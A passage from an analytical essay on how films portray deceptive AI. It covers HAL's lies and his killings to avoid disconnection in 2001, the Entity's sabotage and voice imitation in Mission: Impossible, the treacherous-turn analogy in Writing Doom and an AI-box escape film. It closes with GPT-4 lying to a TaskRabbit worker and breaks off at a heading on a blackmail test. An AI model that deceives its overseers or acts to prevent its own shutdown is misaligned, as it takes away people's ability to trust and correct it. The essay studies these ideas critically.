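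Bowman now lies to HAL, claiming trouble with a transmitter in one of the pods, and asks Poole to look at it. They shut themselves in, switch off the link to HAL, and check that he can't hear them by asking him several times to rotate the pod. The pod doesn't move. They agree to put the unit back as HAL suggested and, if it doesn't fail, to disconnect HAL's higher functions, since he controls every part of the ship. Bowman points out that nobody has ever disconnected a 9000, and he isn't sure what HAL would think about it.

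Kubrick cuts to HAL's red eye and then to a close-up of Poole's lips. The camera pans to Bowman's lips and back, and we don't hear a word. HAL can't hear them either, but he can read their lips.

### Suspense through an intermission

About 18 seconds after that shot begins, the film stops for an intermission. By Idyllopus Press' timings, nearly three minutes pass before the ship reappears. The sequence works like Hitchcock's example of the bomb under the table, with an intermission between the audience seeing the bomb and the explosion.

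When the film resumes, Poole goes out to put the unit back, in shots that closely copy Bowman's earlier trip. A pod rises over the ship, the other man watches from the flight deck, and a face looks out through a visor. Idyllopus Press lists these repetitions and finds a mythic pattern in them, though not every viewer will. More simply, the repetitions also show us the same slow, rather dull maintenance again, now that we have learned HAL knows the men may disconnect him.

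HAL takes control of the pod, attacks Poole with it and sends him tumbling away with a severed air line. Bowman goes after him in another pod and leaves his helmet behind. While he is gone, HAL turns off life support for the three sleeping scientists. When Bowman comes back, HAL won't open the doors. In the dialogue on a University of Illinois course page, Bowman keeps pretending not to know what HAL is talking about until HAL tells him "I could see your lips move". Bowman now learns that HAL lip-read his conversation with Poole, which the audience has known since before the intermission.

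The astronauts have tried to deceive HAL and failed because he saw through it. HAL then deceives them by carrying on as usual while Poole gets ready to go outside. *Hal's Ready for His Close-up*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes him at this point as a character who realises that his crewmates are about to betray him, and expresses awe that a film can create such a complex response to an inanimate object. Kubrick creates some sympathy for HAL by letting us watch the humans go behind his back, whereas Garland creates it for Ava by hiding her intentions.

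HAL's intentions are also partly hidden. The audience knows what he has found out but not what he will do about it, and no scene shows him deciding. He also doesn't quite fit Bostrom's treacherous turn, because he doesn't attack because he has gained power. He has run the whole ship from the start, and he attacks when he learns that two crew members may switch him off. Nothing in the film suggests that he wanted them dead before that.

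Bowman gets back inside by firing the explosive bolts on his pod's door. Kubrick had shown the warning label for such bolts earlier, when the astronauts shut themselves in to talk. Bowman then removes HAL's memory modules one by one while HAL pleads with him, says he is afraid, and finally sings "Daisy Bell". USC's *2001* observes that human and computer have traded places, since Bowman works almost wordlessly, much as HAL did when he killed the sleepers.

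### Lie or mistake?

As HAL goes silent, a recorded briefing by Heywood Floyd, one of the officials who visited the monolith, begins to play. The monolith sent a signal to Jupiter, Discovery's real mission is to investigate it, and HAL was the only one on board who knew. So in his evening chat with Bowman, he was pretending to wonder about rumours he knew to be true. That was strategic deception, and so was hiding what he had learned by reading the astronauts' lips. It is harder to judge whether the AE-35 report was also deceptive.

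Several things suggest that HAL is lying about the fault. He reports it just after Bowman has declined to confide in him, and it concerns the link to Earth. He is oddly relaxed about losing contact while the crew replace the unit. The repair also takes the astronauts outside, where he later kills one of them. But HAL has no obvious reason to harm anybody before he sees them discussing disconnection, and he proposes the very test that could expose him. Bowman says in the pod that this shows integrity. Poole replies that this is true only if HAL knew he was wrong, so he seems to suspect an honest malfunction. HAL kills Poole before the test can be finished, though it might not have settled much anyway, because a liar in control of the ship could presumably make the unit fail.

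HAL may make an earlier mistake when he beats Poole at chess. He calls a move "queen to bishop 3", although from his side of the board it should be bishop 6, and Poole resigns without checking. Idyllopus Press wonders whether HAL was testing him. The mistake could also be an early symptom, or an error by the filmmakers.

Kubrick spoke of HAL's failure as a mistake. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* quotes him telling the interviewer Joseph Gelmis that HAL had a crisis because he "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". HAL breaks down much as a proud person might. Far Out Magazine's *Stanley Kubrick once explained the purpose of HAL* reports that in the same interview Kubrick called HAL the central character of this part of the film. He said the filmmakers wanted to convey a world shared with machines that are at least as intelligent as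 humans and have the same emotional potential.

Clarke's novel, which came out a few months after the film, traces the trouble further back, to HAL's orders to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. According to a chapter summary in LitCharts' study guide *2001*, the conflict between truth and concealment wears HAL down and he begins to make errors. He might still have coped if he had not faced disconnection, which to him means death. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, the philosopher Dennett (2020) quotes the novel's comparison of HAL to "a neurotic who could not observe his own symptoms", who would have denied making mistakes.

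In Clarke's sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer reaches the same diagnosis. HAL was built to process information without distorting or concealing it, and Floyd then ordered him to conceal some of it. Killing the crew would let him obey both instructions, because he would have nobody left to lie to. In the 1984 film of the sequel, the order comes from the White House instead of Floyd.

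On Clarke's account, the original fault is in HAL's instructions. Each order was clear enough, but nobody seems to have told him what to do when he couldn't follow both. The astronauts' own superiors on Earth chose to deceive them and used HAL to do it.

The two explanations are compatible, since Clarke explains why HAL began to err and Kubrick explains why HAL couldn't bear having erred. In both, the fault report is a mistake. But they come from a sequel and an interview, and the film leaves out the evidence for them. Kubrick didn't want the film to be explicit, and said people would appreciate the Mona Lisa less if Leonardo had written on the canvas why she was smiling.

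### The explanation Kubrick left out

A draft of the script from December 1965, available as The Script Savant's *2001 A Space Odyssey*, still contains the explanation. It has no talk in the pod and no lip-reading. Early in the voyage, Poole and Bowman discuss a rumour that the sleeping scientists know something they don't. They decide to ask HAL, because they think Earth might keep something from the crew but never from him. Poole reads him a list of statements to mark true or false. The last is that the mission has no purpose except to continue the space program and learn about the planets, and HAL says this is true.

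HAL later reports that the antenna unit is about to fail, and then that its replacement is too. The astronauts test both and find them sound. Mission Control suspects an "obsessional error" of a kind it has seen before and compares it to human neurosis. After HAL predicts a third failure, Bowman radios Earth to recommend disconnecting him. Mission Control is partway through its answer when the picture fades, and HAL announces that the unit has failed. The astronauts conclude that he was right. HAL hopes this has restored their confidence in his "integrity and reliability", and Bowman apologises. Soon afterwards, a pod runs Poole down.

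This is a better deception than anything HAL does in the film. Here he wins back the trust of two suspicious men with a failure he may well have arranged, and a first-time audience could easily believe him too.

The draft also explains HAL's behaviour at length. After the disconnection, an expert named Simonson tells Bowman by radio that HAL had orders to lie about this one subject, while the rest of his programming made him tell the truth. Simonson suggests that the conflict produced something like neurotic symptoms, which may have centred on the antenna because HAL blamed the people at the other end of it, and that the threat of disconnection was the last straw. "We have ordered him to disobey his conscience," Simonson says, though he calls the theory very speculative. If he is right, HAL could have believed the fault reports while still acting on a wish to be rid of Earth, which would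 put them somewhere between lies and mistakes.

In the draft, Floyd's recorded briefing comes straight after Simonson's speech. The finished film keeps the briefing and drops Simonson. Viewers therefore learn that HAL was keeping a secret, but have to work out for themselves whether it had anything to do with the murders. Floyd made the recording before the ship left, so he doesn't mention them. The Register's *2001* (2018) describes another early script, in which a benevolent second HAL tries to thwart his evil twin. That version would have been easier to follow, but it would have made the problem one bad computer instead of the orders people gave HAL.

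### Which HAL people remember

If the conflicting orders are explained mostly outside the film, we might expect people to remember the deception better than the orders. A handful of articles can give a rough idea of what comes to mind when someone needs HAL as an example, though they can't show what audiences in general remember.

In *Bad Machines*, a Goethe-Institut essay about deceitful technology, Jolly retells the antenna fault, the appeal to human error and the lip-reading. She takes HAL to represent AI that secretly gathers information and uses it against people, but she doesn't mention his orders. Yet the secret orders that a company gave its android are central to her summary of Ridley Scott's *Alien* (1979). In that film the heroine discovers the orders while the android is still a threat, and they explain what he has been doing. This may be why these orders are easier to remember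 than HAL's.

Some people do remember HAL's orders. At the start of 2001, a columnist wrote in eWeek's *Getting Down to the Truth* that HAL became psychotic when ordered to conceal facts from users, which summarizes Clarke's explanation. Others focus on HAL himself rather than on his orders or his deception. The Conversation's *AI like HAL 9000 can never exist because real emotions aren’t programmable* dwells on the moment when he says he is afraid. Mind Matters (2026) describes him as arrogant, and Walsh (2020), in *I'm sorry, Dave. I’m afraid I can’t do that*, counts him among cinema's greatest villains.

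*The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that an obedient AI may be more dangerous than a rebellious one. It contrasts HAL, who kills to preserve his mission, with Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, which kills to preserve itself. Its real examples include trading algorithms that set off a sudden market crash in pursuit of speed and profit, and a YouTube recommender that promoted controversy because it kept people watching. It also cites military simulations suggesting that drones might disable communication links that got in the way of a mission. The drone example sounds a lot like what HAL does with the AE-35 antenna unit, which Brookings doesn't mention.

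The general argument doesn't depend on HAL, and it is a useful reminder that a system can do great harm without lying to anyone or rebelling. But HAL is an awkward example of obedience. He is refusing an order from the mission's commander when he says the line that Brookings quotes at the beginning and end, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that". In Clarke's version he breaks down because he can't reconcile two orders, not because he carries out one too literally. Stating the mission's goal more carefully wouldn't have helped him much if he still had to lie about it. HAL also gives Bowman both of the motives that Brookings separates, saying first that the mission is too important for him to let Bowman jeopardise it, and then that he can't allow the astronauts to disconnect him.

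## Mission: Impossible: a deceiving AI with no face

HAL has only a calm voice and a red eye, but Kubrick can cut to the eye to show the audience that HAL is watching. The Entity, the AI in the two latest *Mission: Impossible* films, gives a director less to film. It has spread through the world's computer networks, so it has no body and no particular location, and it hardly ever speaks.

*Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) are two halves of one story. Christopher McQuarrie directed both and wrote them with Erik Jendresen. Tom Cruise plays Ethan Hunt, an American secret agent whose team specialises in disguises and break-ins. In the first film, Ethan and several governments chase a two-part key that can unlock the Entity's source code. In the second, he must dive to a sunken submarine to reach the code before the Entity starts a nuclear war.

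### A phantom submarine and a borrowed voice

The first film opens with the sinking of the Sevastopol, a new Russian stealth submarine. The crew have switched on an AI defence system. Their instruments show a nonexistent enemy submarine attacking, and they fire a torpedo at it. The torpedo turns round and hits the Sevastopol, killing everyone aboard.

Much later, Denlinger, the US Director of National Intelligence, reveals that the Entity began as a cyber weapon and was meant to sabotage the Sevastopol as a test of its abilities. So somebody was evaluating it when it went out of control. But we never see these people come to trust it, the part of the story that takes up most of *Ex Machina*.

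The next big deception takes place in Venice. Gabriel, a killer from Ethan's past who now works for the Entity, announces that he will get the whole key if either Ilsa or Grace dies. Ethan sets off to find them, with his teammate Benji guiding him over the radio. The Entity breaks into the radio link, imitates Benji's voice and sends Ethan into a fight with Paris, one of Gabriel's assassins. Ethan wins and spares her, but meanwhile Gabriel kills Ilsa.

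The third deception is much larger. The Entity can get into defence and financial networks everywhere, and once it can alter records, no government can rely on its own information. Film Comment (2025) notes that characters in the second film warn several times that "We are now in the reality of the Entity". The Entity takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another, and the American president has to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive strike while she still controls hers. Governments are already competing for the key because each wants to own the Entity, so it doesn't have to invent a rivalry between them.

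The Entity mostly doesn't have to earn its victims' confidence, as a con artist usually does, because it tampers with things they already trust, such as their sonar, a friend's voice or their own files. This makes it more like a forger than a pool hustler. It is also not much like the machine in Bostrom's treacherous turn, which has to behave well for a long time before it can strike.

These deceptions get harder to stage as they get bigger. On the submarine, McQuarrie can show a few frightened men in a small room looking at a screen, and in Venice he can show one man listening to a voice. But when the AI deceives every government at once, no single face can show trust turning into horror, and the characters mostly have to tell each other what is happening.

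### Giving the Entity something to look at

McQuarrie did give the Entity a kind of eye, a swirling pattern of light. Dark Horizons' *McQuarrie Talks Changing M:I-7's Entity* (2023) quotes him as saying that it was originally red and twitched. Friends and family at an early screening compared it to the Eye of Sauron in *The Lord of the Rings*, so he turned it blue. He also brought out the blue in projected lights elsewhere in the film, which made the Entity seem to be everywhere.

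At a late screening, the director Edgar Wright asked whether the Entity could have a sound or a musical cue. McQuarrie was baffled because he thought he had used one throughout the film. When he checked, he found that the cue accompanied the Entity's effects on people but was missing whenever the Entity itself was on screen. He had to create another sound at the last moment.

We can tell from a light and a noise that the Entity is present, but not what it is thinking. Ava has a face, so she can both plan the deception and carry it out in front of us. McQuarrie divides these two jobs between the Entity and Gabriel. SlashFilm's *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning's Big Bad* says that the Entity doesn't seem to care about Ethan at all, while Gabriel killed a woman who mattered to Ethan and wants to destroy him and the people he loves. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' interview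 with the film's editor similarly describes the Venice chase as a contest with both Gabriel's "corporeal threat" and the Entity.

McQuarrie had already cast an actor as the human villain, and lost him to a scheduling conflict, before the filmmakers thought of the Entity. He told Gizmodo that he had asked himself what fears people were bringing to the cinema now that the Cold War and the war on terror had faded, and that he settled on anxiety about technology.

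In the second film, Gabriel has fallen out with the Entity and wants to control it himself, but he is still the man Ethan has to beat. The Entity has other human helpers from a doomsday cult, including one who tries to kill Ethan aboard an American submarine. Although the Entity is in every network on Earth, the climax is largely a fight between Ethan and Gabriel in old biplanes.

McQuarrie also uses masks and pickpockets, as the series always has. Grace wears a mask of an arms dealer's face and brings the key to the director of the CIA, who expects to buy it from the dealer. Ethan picks Gabriel's pocket while they fight on the roof of a train, and Gabriel escapes thinking he still has the key. In these scenes the audience can see who is fooling whom. The Entity's imitation of Benji is the same trick as a mask, and for that reason it is probably the Entity's most effective deception on screen.

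The films still have to explain what the Entity is. According to TheWrap's *After ‘Dead Reckoning’ Criticism*, McQuarrie shot the second film to be told out of order, but it didn't work when he assembled it. It still didn't work in chronological order, because whichever scene came first had people discussing the Entity before the audience knew what it was. He ended up adding an opening voiceover that explains what the Entity is, what it wants and how it operates. Audiences understand a human con artist much faster, and they can enjoy wondering about the con artist's motives.

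No Film School's *Should You Write a Movie with AI as the Antagonist?* cites this difficulty as a reason to avoid such villains. It points to the disappointing returns of *M3gan 2.0*, *Tron: Ares* and the latest *Mission: Impossible*, and claims that audiences "just don't care" when characters warn that the Entity is too clever to outthink. It advises writers who insist on an AI villain to give it beliefs and consider a smaller setting, as in *2001* and *Ex Machina*. The advice is sensible, but the box office is weak evidence for it. The killer doll in *M3gan 2.0* has a face, and *Dead Reckoning* competed with *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer*.

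At least one critic likes the Entity better without a face. In *Dead Reckoning Part One has a truly great modern villain*, Buckmaster thinks an enemy that is "nowhere, everywhere" and has no human features may be the ultimate one for an action film. He could be right about the idea, which is frightening, even if it leaves McQuarrie with a problem in almost every scene.

The films also cost far more than *Ex Machina*, which Garland made for $15 million. Estimates put the cost of *Dead Reckoning* at $291 million gross, or $220 million net, and that of *The Final Reckoning* at between $300 million and $400 million. Presumably little of this went on the Entity. The series relies on stunts and foreign locations whoever the villain is, and the pandemic and an actors' strike interrupted filming. Still, writers have little reason to confine a story about an AI that has infiltrated every network to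 one location, whereas the plot of *Ex Machina* can depend on who controls the doors of one house. Each of the two films earned between $570 million and $600 million at the box office, which was considered disappointing given their budgets.

### Conning the Entity

By the end of *The Final Reckoning*, the heroes are trying to deceive the Entity in turn. It has told Ethan that it wants access to a digital bunker in South Africa, where it can survive the nuclear war, and the team uses this as bait. Luther, the team's hacker, has written malware called the Poison Pill. If Ethan can connect it to a module from the sunken submarine, the Entity will try to enter the bunker's computers but enter a small drive instead. Grace then has about the blink of an eye to trap it there.

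An AI that can predict people and read their files ought to be hard to fool. The heroes partly get round this by relying on things that aren't on any network. Luther works in an off-grid laboratory, and a former CIA analyst on a remote island has memorised the submarine's position. McQuarrie shows the audience the plan before the team carries it out, choosing suspense over surprise. He also gives the team a deadline of three days before the Entity controls the last of the world's nuclear weapons.

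The con works, but the Entity's reaction is hard to enjoy. The director Guillermo del Toro noticed this too. CinemaBlend's *Guillermo Del Toro Had A Wild Mission: Impossible 8 Note* reports that he told McQuarrie, "I want to hear the Entity scream," because he wanted to feel that it knew it had lost. McQuarrie turned him down. He thought a scream "completely thwarted the emotion of the movie", which comes from whether Ethan and his friends will live. Kubrick gave HAL a scene like the one del Toro wanted, but by then the audience had heard HAL talk for most of the voyage. A scream would have given the Entity a personality in its last few seconds, after two films in which it hardly had one.

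### What does the Entity want?

SlashFilm complains, half seriously, that nobody in the first film asks the Entity how it feels, and says we never clearly learn what it wants. The writer gathers from the Entity's henchmen that it became sentient, immediately tried to protect itself from interference, and mainly wants to be left alone.

If so, most of its lies make sense. Anyone who takes the key to the Sevastopol can destroy or control the Entity, so it has a good reason to put the submarine out of reach and keep the key away from Ethan. Survival is an intermediate goal in Bostrom's sense. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, similarly says of *Dead Reckoning* and *The Terminator* that when a fictional AI tries to take over the world, this is usually a means to something else. It also groups *Dead Reckoning* with stories in which people gave an AI aims that seemed beneficial or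 morally neutral, but that description is too generous to the Entity, which was built as a weapon for sabotage.

Self-preservation explains less of the Entity's behaviour in the second film. Killing nearly everyone would remove the people who might delete it, but also the people who keep its power stations and networks running, and it is hard to tell what it would do in its bunker afterwards. Sentience doesn't explain much either, since being able to feel things is not in itself a reason to lie or start a war. The Entity's deceptions serve a recognisable goal while it is protecting itself, but once it decides to end the world, they mostly confirm that it is the villain.

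### What Bruce Reed said about Biden

There is also a well-documented claim that *Dead Reckoning* added to President Biden's worries about AI. In *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press report from 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI, Boak and O'Brien (2023) wrote that he had watched the film one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed told them that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

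So Reed claimed only that the film gave Biden more to worry about, not that it started his concern, led him to sign the order, or changed the order's text. Two days later, Fortune (2023) went further and wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign, but its only support was Reed's remark.

Reed said Biden had also seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, bad AI poetry, and voice cloning that can produce a whole fake conversation from only three seconds of someone's speech. Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his Cabinet at two more. He questioned technology executives and civil society groups. In June, before the film opened in American cinemas on 12 July, he told a gathering of advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed.

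The order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, and told the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling and watermarking AI-generated content. Boak and O'Brien trace Biden's interest in labelling to false images and sounds, and mention his worry that scammers would call older people and imitate their relatives. The Entity imitates Benji's voice in a similar way, but Biden had heard real voice cloning, so even this resemblance can't show that he got the idea from the film.

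Popverse credits the film with only "a slight influence" and says it is unclear when Biden watched it. He must have watched it before he signed the order, because the Associated Press reported the viewing and the order on the same morning. But to show that the film had an effect, we would need to know what he thought or intended beforehand and what he changed afterwards, and Reed described neither. One president's reaction also couldn't tell us much about other viewers, and experiments on how films affect people's beliefs are a better guide to that.

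President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed his own, which, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers take part voluntarily. The Western Journal's *Trump Signs Modified AI Executive Order Behind Closed Doors* (2026) quotes a passage in which Trump takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that the previous administration had placed on them. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that another order and an agreement with the industry followed in September, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating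 them.

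## Writing Doom: screenwriters try to explain the turn

Christopher McQuarrie had to add a voiceover to *The Final Reckoning* so that audiences would know what the Entity was. *Writing Doom* (2024), a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd, a British filmmaker who mostly edits factual video, is nearly all explanation. It takes place in the writers' room of a British television drama. The network's executives want the next season's villain to be an artificial superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than humans at a wide range of mental tasks. The writers look for a plot in which their heroes can beat it, and Max, a newcomer doing a PhD in machine learning, keeps telling them why their ideas wouldn't work.

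The film won the grand prize in the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), a contest for creative work about the risks of superintelligence. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on those risks, had planned to give five prizes of $10,000 each. After its nine judges reviewed more than 180 entries, it added a sixth prize, of $20,000, for Shepherd, partly because her film conveyed the contest's message so well. The judges work on AI risk or on communicating it, so the prize doesn't show how the film affects anyone else.

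### A villain nobody can beat

Jerry, the head writer, has been with the show since it began and doesn't care for science fiction. Early on, he and Max interrupt each other, one objecting that a superintelligence is a bad villain because it would be too easy to defeat, the other because it would be impossible. Shepherd expects most viewers to start out thinking it would be too easy, because they assume we could just turn it off.

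The writers first ask why the machine would do anything bad. Max says that a sufficiently clever AI told to win at chess might take over the world's computers and electricity to play better, and that one told to increase happiness might keep a trillion rats on heroin. Someone objects that an AI that smart would know what we meant. Gail, the technology consultant, answers that we know what our genes "meant" by making us like sex, and we invented condoms anyway. Another suggestion is to keep the AI on an underground computer with no internet. Max asks them to imagine Einstein in a prison run by Neanderthals, where he would presumably persuade a guard to let him out eventually.

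They then play a plot-building game in which one team plays the heroes and the other plays the AI. The heroes ask the AI to let them change its goals, and it refuses, as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. They try force, but it has already copied itself onto a million hard drives. They decide to cut off the world's electricity, and have to explain how they would get every country to cut its power at the same time to fight an enemy nobody can see. When Max has to say how the AI would kill everybody, he admits he doesn't know, just as he doesn't know which moves Stockfish, a chess program no human can beat, would use to beat him.

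Jerry complains that the AI's side can't keep winning just by being smart. As a writer he has a point. Max himself says that a season needs an enemy the heroes can defeat after enough struggle, whereas in real life people sometimes just lose. Jerry phones the producers, who tell him to drop the "super" and do a normal AI story. The writers move the season to the present day and have their heroes try to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

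Shepherd's own film doesn't have this problem, because its conflict is between Max and Jerry, either of whom could win. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"* (2024), she told Gus Docker how she wrote the film. She chose a single room because the contest left her little time, and rewatched *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror slowly wins over eleven others, to see how to do it. Big action scenes had never made her afraid of AI, but seeing clever people follow the arguments and fail to find a way out did.

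### A week before the shoot

Shepherd had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2018 and thought she understood the subject. Then she wrote a line in which a character says we can just turn the AI off, and thought that maybe we could. She told the Future of Life Institute that this became her method. Whenever she didn't understand something, she had a character object that it sounded silly or contrived, then read until she could write the reply.

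She wrote the first draft quickly and sent it to a friend who does AI safety research. He read it closely, asked for a number of changes and approved it. She decided that the script was accurate and, as she says with some irony, that everyone in AI safety agrees about everything. She then worked on casting and organising, and didn't show the script to another expert until about a week before filming.

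The second reader liked the script but thought it had missed the main point, the treacherous turn, and that without it the rest was interesting but not really worrying. The treacherous turn is Bostrom's argument that an AI with bad aims would behave well until nobody could stop it.

Shepherd doesn't give the reader's reasons, but they are easy to guess. The chess machine and the drugged rats show that an AI might have the wrong goal. Taken alone, that is a reason to test every system carefully and switch off the bad ones, as engineers do with other faulty products. In the finished film, one of the writers likewise proposes watching for suspicious behaviour and turning the machine off when it starts stealing electricity. Only the treacherous turn explains why an AI with the wrong goal might show no suspicious behaviour.

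Shepherd attributes her readers' disagreement to changes in the field. Her draft relied on Bostrom's book, which the first reader considered foundational, while the second was thinking about today's language models. This can't be the whole explanation, since the treacherous turn comes from the same book. The second reader also questioned several things that the first had praised. One was a line summing up the institute's worry, which Shepherd had copied from the contest's web page and which she kept. It may be Max's line that once we create something generally smarter than us, "we lose control by default", since the contest brief says nearly the same thing.

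Shepherd rejected some of the other corrections too. One character says ChatGPT wants to be helpful, which the reader thought was a poor description of a language model. Shepherd felt that more precise wording made the characters talk like a philosophy paper, and that characters who aren't experts could be slightly wrong, especially if the line was funny.

### The child who inherits a company

Shepherd admits that the treacherous turn is "a little bit more shoehorned" into the script than everything else. It takes up one of the longer monologues, which Max begins after someone tells him that his idea of an AI pretending to be on our side sounds contrived.

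He says to imagine that you are five years old and have inherited a company worth billions. You need a clever adult who will run it without stealing your money. All the candidates are smarter than you are. You can give them a trial and watch for anything odd, but every adult knows when someone is watching. The crooks will be as helpful as the honest ones while they gain more control of the company, and then they will turn on you.

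So far, this is the treacherous turn set in a boardroom instead of a sandbox. Max then adds that the child is more likely to choose a bad adult than a good one. An adult who cares about her will seem mean for telling her not to have ice cream for dinner every night, while a crook will tell her that ice cream is great for her teeth.

Suppose, for example, that ten adults apply, five honest and five crooked. The crooked ones all set out to please the child, and she likes all five. Three of the honest ones say something about vegetables or bedtime, so she likes only the other two. If she picks at random from the seven she likes, her chance of hiring an honest adult is two in seven, or about 29%, compared with 50% if she had picked at random from all ten.

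The ice cream also raises a different problem, sycophancy. An adult who tells the child what she wants to hear may be planning to rob her, but may just enjoy being liked, which requires no secret plan. This fits Max's description of machine learning a moment earlier, in which people watch the system during training and give it something like a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A system trained that way could learn to recommend ice cream without ever intending to take over the company. The monologue therefore contains two warnings, that judges can't recognise a good actor and that they may reward the wrong behaviour, and a viewer hearing it once could easily confuse them.

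The analogy is weaker on where the bad adults come from. The child chooses among people whose characters are already formed, whereas developers shape the system they are testing. Ben Goertzel relied on that influence when he argued that a well-taught machine would probably come to hold good values. A real heiress would also have trustees and could ask for references. Max allows the child neither, with some reason. When one of the writers asks how goals form inside current AI systems, Max says that researchers have basically no idea, so for now nobody can vouch for a system with much confidence.

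### Showing a lie and explaining a test

*Ex Machina* doesn't need a speech like Max's because Garland shows the deception on screen. That takes only a deceiver, a victim and something the victim wrongly believes. Once Ava leaves Caleb behind the locked door, any viewer can see that she deceived him.

The argument behind the treacherous turn is harder to film because it is that good behaviour in a test doesn't prove a machine is honest. An honest machine and a lying one would give the same answers, so a scene of the test would look the same with either. If the director then reveals the lie, the audience gets evidence that, according to Bostrom, the testers would not have. Viewers may well conclude that Caleb should have been more careful, when the argument is that care might not have helped. To make that clear, somebody has to compare the machine with a different one that would have behaved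 identically. A film can do this with an analogy or a lecture, and Shepherd concedes that Max's speech is a bit of both.

One script can't prove that the difficulty is general, and some of the awkwardness in this one must be due to haste. Shepherd had tried to have Max introduce each of the earlier ideas and let the others play with it, extend it and argue over it, but she had about a week for the treacherous turn. Even so, the speech works. Another writer agrees eagerly about the ice cream, citing nephews, and later, when the heroes want to cut off the power, a brief mention of the five-year-old's company is enough to explain why they would be too late. Pluimers (2025) reproduces some YouTube comments on the film in *Writing Doom*, a post on a programmer's blog, and the first commenter calls the five-year-old's problem "a fantastic analogy". He picked comments that interested him, so they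 show only that some viewers understood the point.

### Good films from bad arguments

Shepherd is uneasy about how persuasive films like hers can be. She told the Future of Life Institute that a mistaken argument can make as good a film as a sound one, and often a better one. People want the world to work like a story with heroes, and a villainous American government is much easier to write than one full of complicated people, some selfish and some trying hard. She believes what *Writing Doom* says about AI, but she knows she could also have made a film about how the risk doesn't matter, so any film with a message feels a little like propaganda to her. Docker replied that there are good arguments behind her film, which may be true, but viewers can't tell that from how gripping it is.

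The structure she borrowed adds to her worry. In *12 Angry Men* the lone dissenter is the one worth listening to, and an audience that recognises the pattern will probably expect the same of Max. The same structure would make a student with a silly theory just as convincing. Docker asked whether she had considered adding a second machine-learning expert who disagreed with Max. She could see the comedy in two specialists drifting into jargon and then remembering that they had a room to win over, but she had limited space and didn't want to add arguments she found weak just for balance. Max does say that the arguments are "really fuzzy", a line she added because a reader told her to, but nobody else in the room knows enough to say which parts are fuzzy.

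She has felt the same effect as a viewer. *Slaughterbots*, the institute's short film about autonomous weapons, left her much more afraid of them. She says she would still fear them more than engineered pandemics, even if she read that pandemics were a far bigger problem.

### Letting the machine talk

Gaëtan Selle took the opposite approach in *Escape Experiment* (2023), a French film of just under 15 minutes. According to Shortfilmwire's *Expérience évasion*, an increasingly powerful AI tries to escape onto the web one night, and only the brilliant programmer who keeps her confined and a janitor who happens to be there at the wrong time stand in her way. Selle took the idea from Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment and crowdfunded the film's budget of about $3,000.

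In *Escape Experiment*, nobody has to explain that an AI might manipulate its keepers, because we watch one attempt it. But Selle found it hard to come up with a believable way for a superintelligent AI to outwit her gatekeeper. He expected some viewers to find his version far-fetched and others to think it didn't go far enough. In *Writing Doom*, Max can strengthen his case by admitting that he has no idea how a superintelligence would win, since anyone who could predict its moves could match it. *Escape Experiment* can't rely on the same admission, because its script has to show what the AI does.

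In one of the comments that Pluimers copied, the commenter suggests a scene that would get around this. Max writes down a plan for killing everyone and passes it to Gail, who has promised never to reveal it. She reads it, is horrified, and says there is no way we could stop it. Jerry demands to see it, and they both refuse. The audience would never learn the plan and would have to judge it from Gail's face. It's a good scene, but it roughly fits Shepherd's worry, because it would work equally well if the paper were blank.

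### Putting the wonder back

In Shepherd's later short, *Seat at the Table*, a girl or young woman called Eva visits her father's AI company and meets its flagship system, Liam, whom she pictures as a polite and very bright child. The company's co-founder says the latest version, Liam 7, is too dangerous to release, and Eva begins to doubt that her father can control what he has made. The machine seems childlike here, a little like Ava, whereas in the child-heir analogy a human child judges adult machines.

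Suzy Shepherd wrote in her online announcement of *Writing Doom* that the film is for people who know fairly little about AI, and is meant to show them quickly what the technology is and how far it has come. The early drafts concentrated on the risks, and she struggled with them. She then realised that she had chosen the subject because it was interesting as well as important. Adding a sense of wonder solved the problem, and she thinks the film is much better for it. She says it is always hard to tell how a film affects people new to AI, and that she found viewers' anecdotes about this one extremely helpful.

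In the film after that, Shepherd wants to try "making prevention sexy". She thinks AI stories, including her own, tend to be so gloomy that they discourage people from doing anything. The usual remedy is to show how good the future could be, but that has almost no effect on her. At the end of *Writing Doom*, Jerry's writers settle on a season about prevention, but the film ends before they write it.

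## Real tests and incidents reported as thrillers

Suzy Shepherd worries that a mistaken argument can make as gripping a film as a sound one. Real events can mislead people in the same way when they are told as stories. In a popular example, GPT-4 got a stranger to solve a CAPTCHA for it by lying about its eyesight. When the historian Yuval Noah Harari told this story on *The Daily Show*, the audience gasped.

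Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the story "wildly misleading" because the researchers had told GPT-4 to use a fake name, Mary Brown, and to hire a human to open an account on a website called 2Captcha. They also gave it a credit card and said it already had an account on TaskRabbit, where people hire others for odd jobs. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, add that GPT-4 couldn't browse the web, so a researcher did it for GPT-4.

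The prompt Quanta quotes doesn't mention eyesight, so GPT-4 may well have come up with that lie unaided. But people had given it the job and chosen the false name it used. Anyone who heard only Harari's version could easily think GPT-4 had devised the whole scheme.

### The blackmail test

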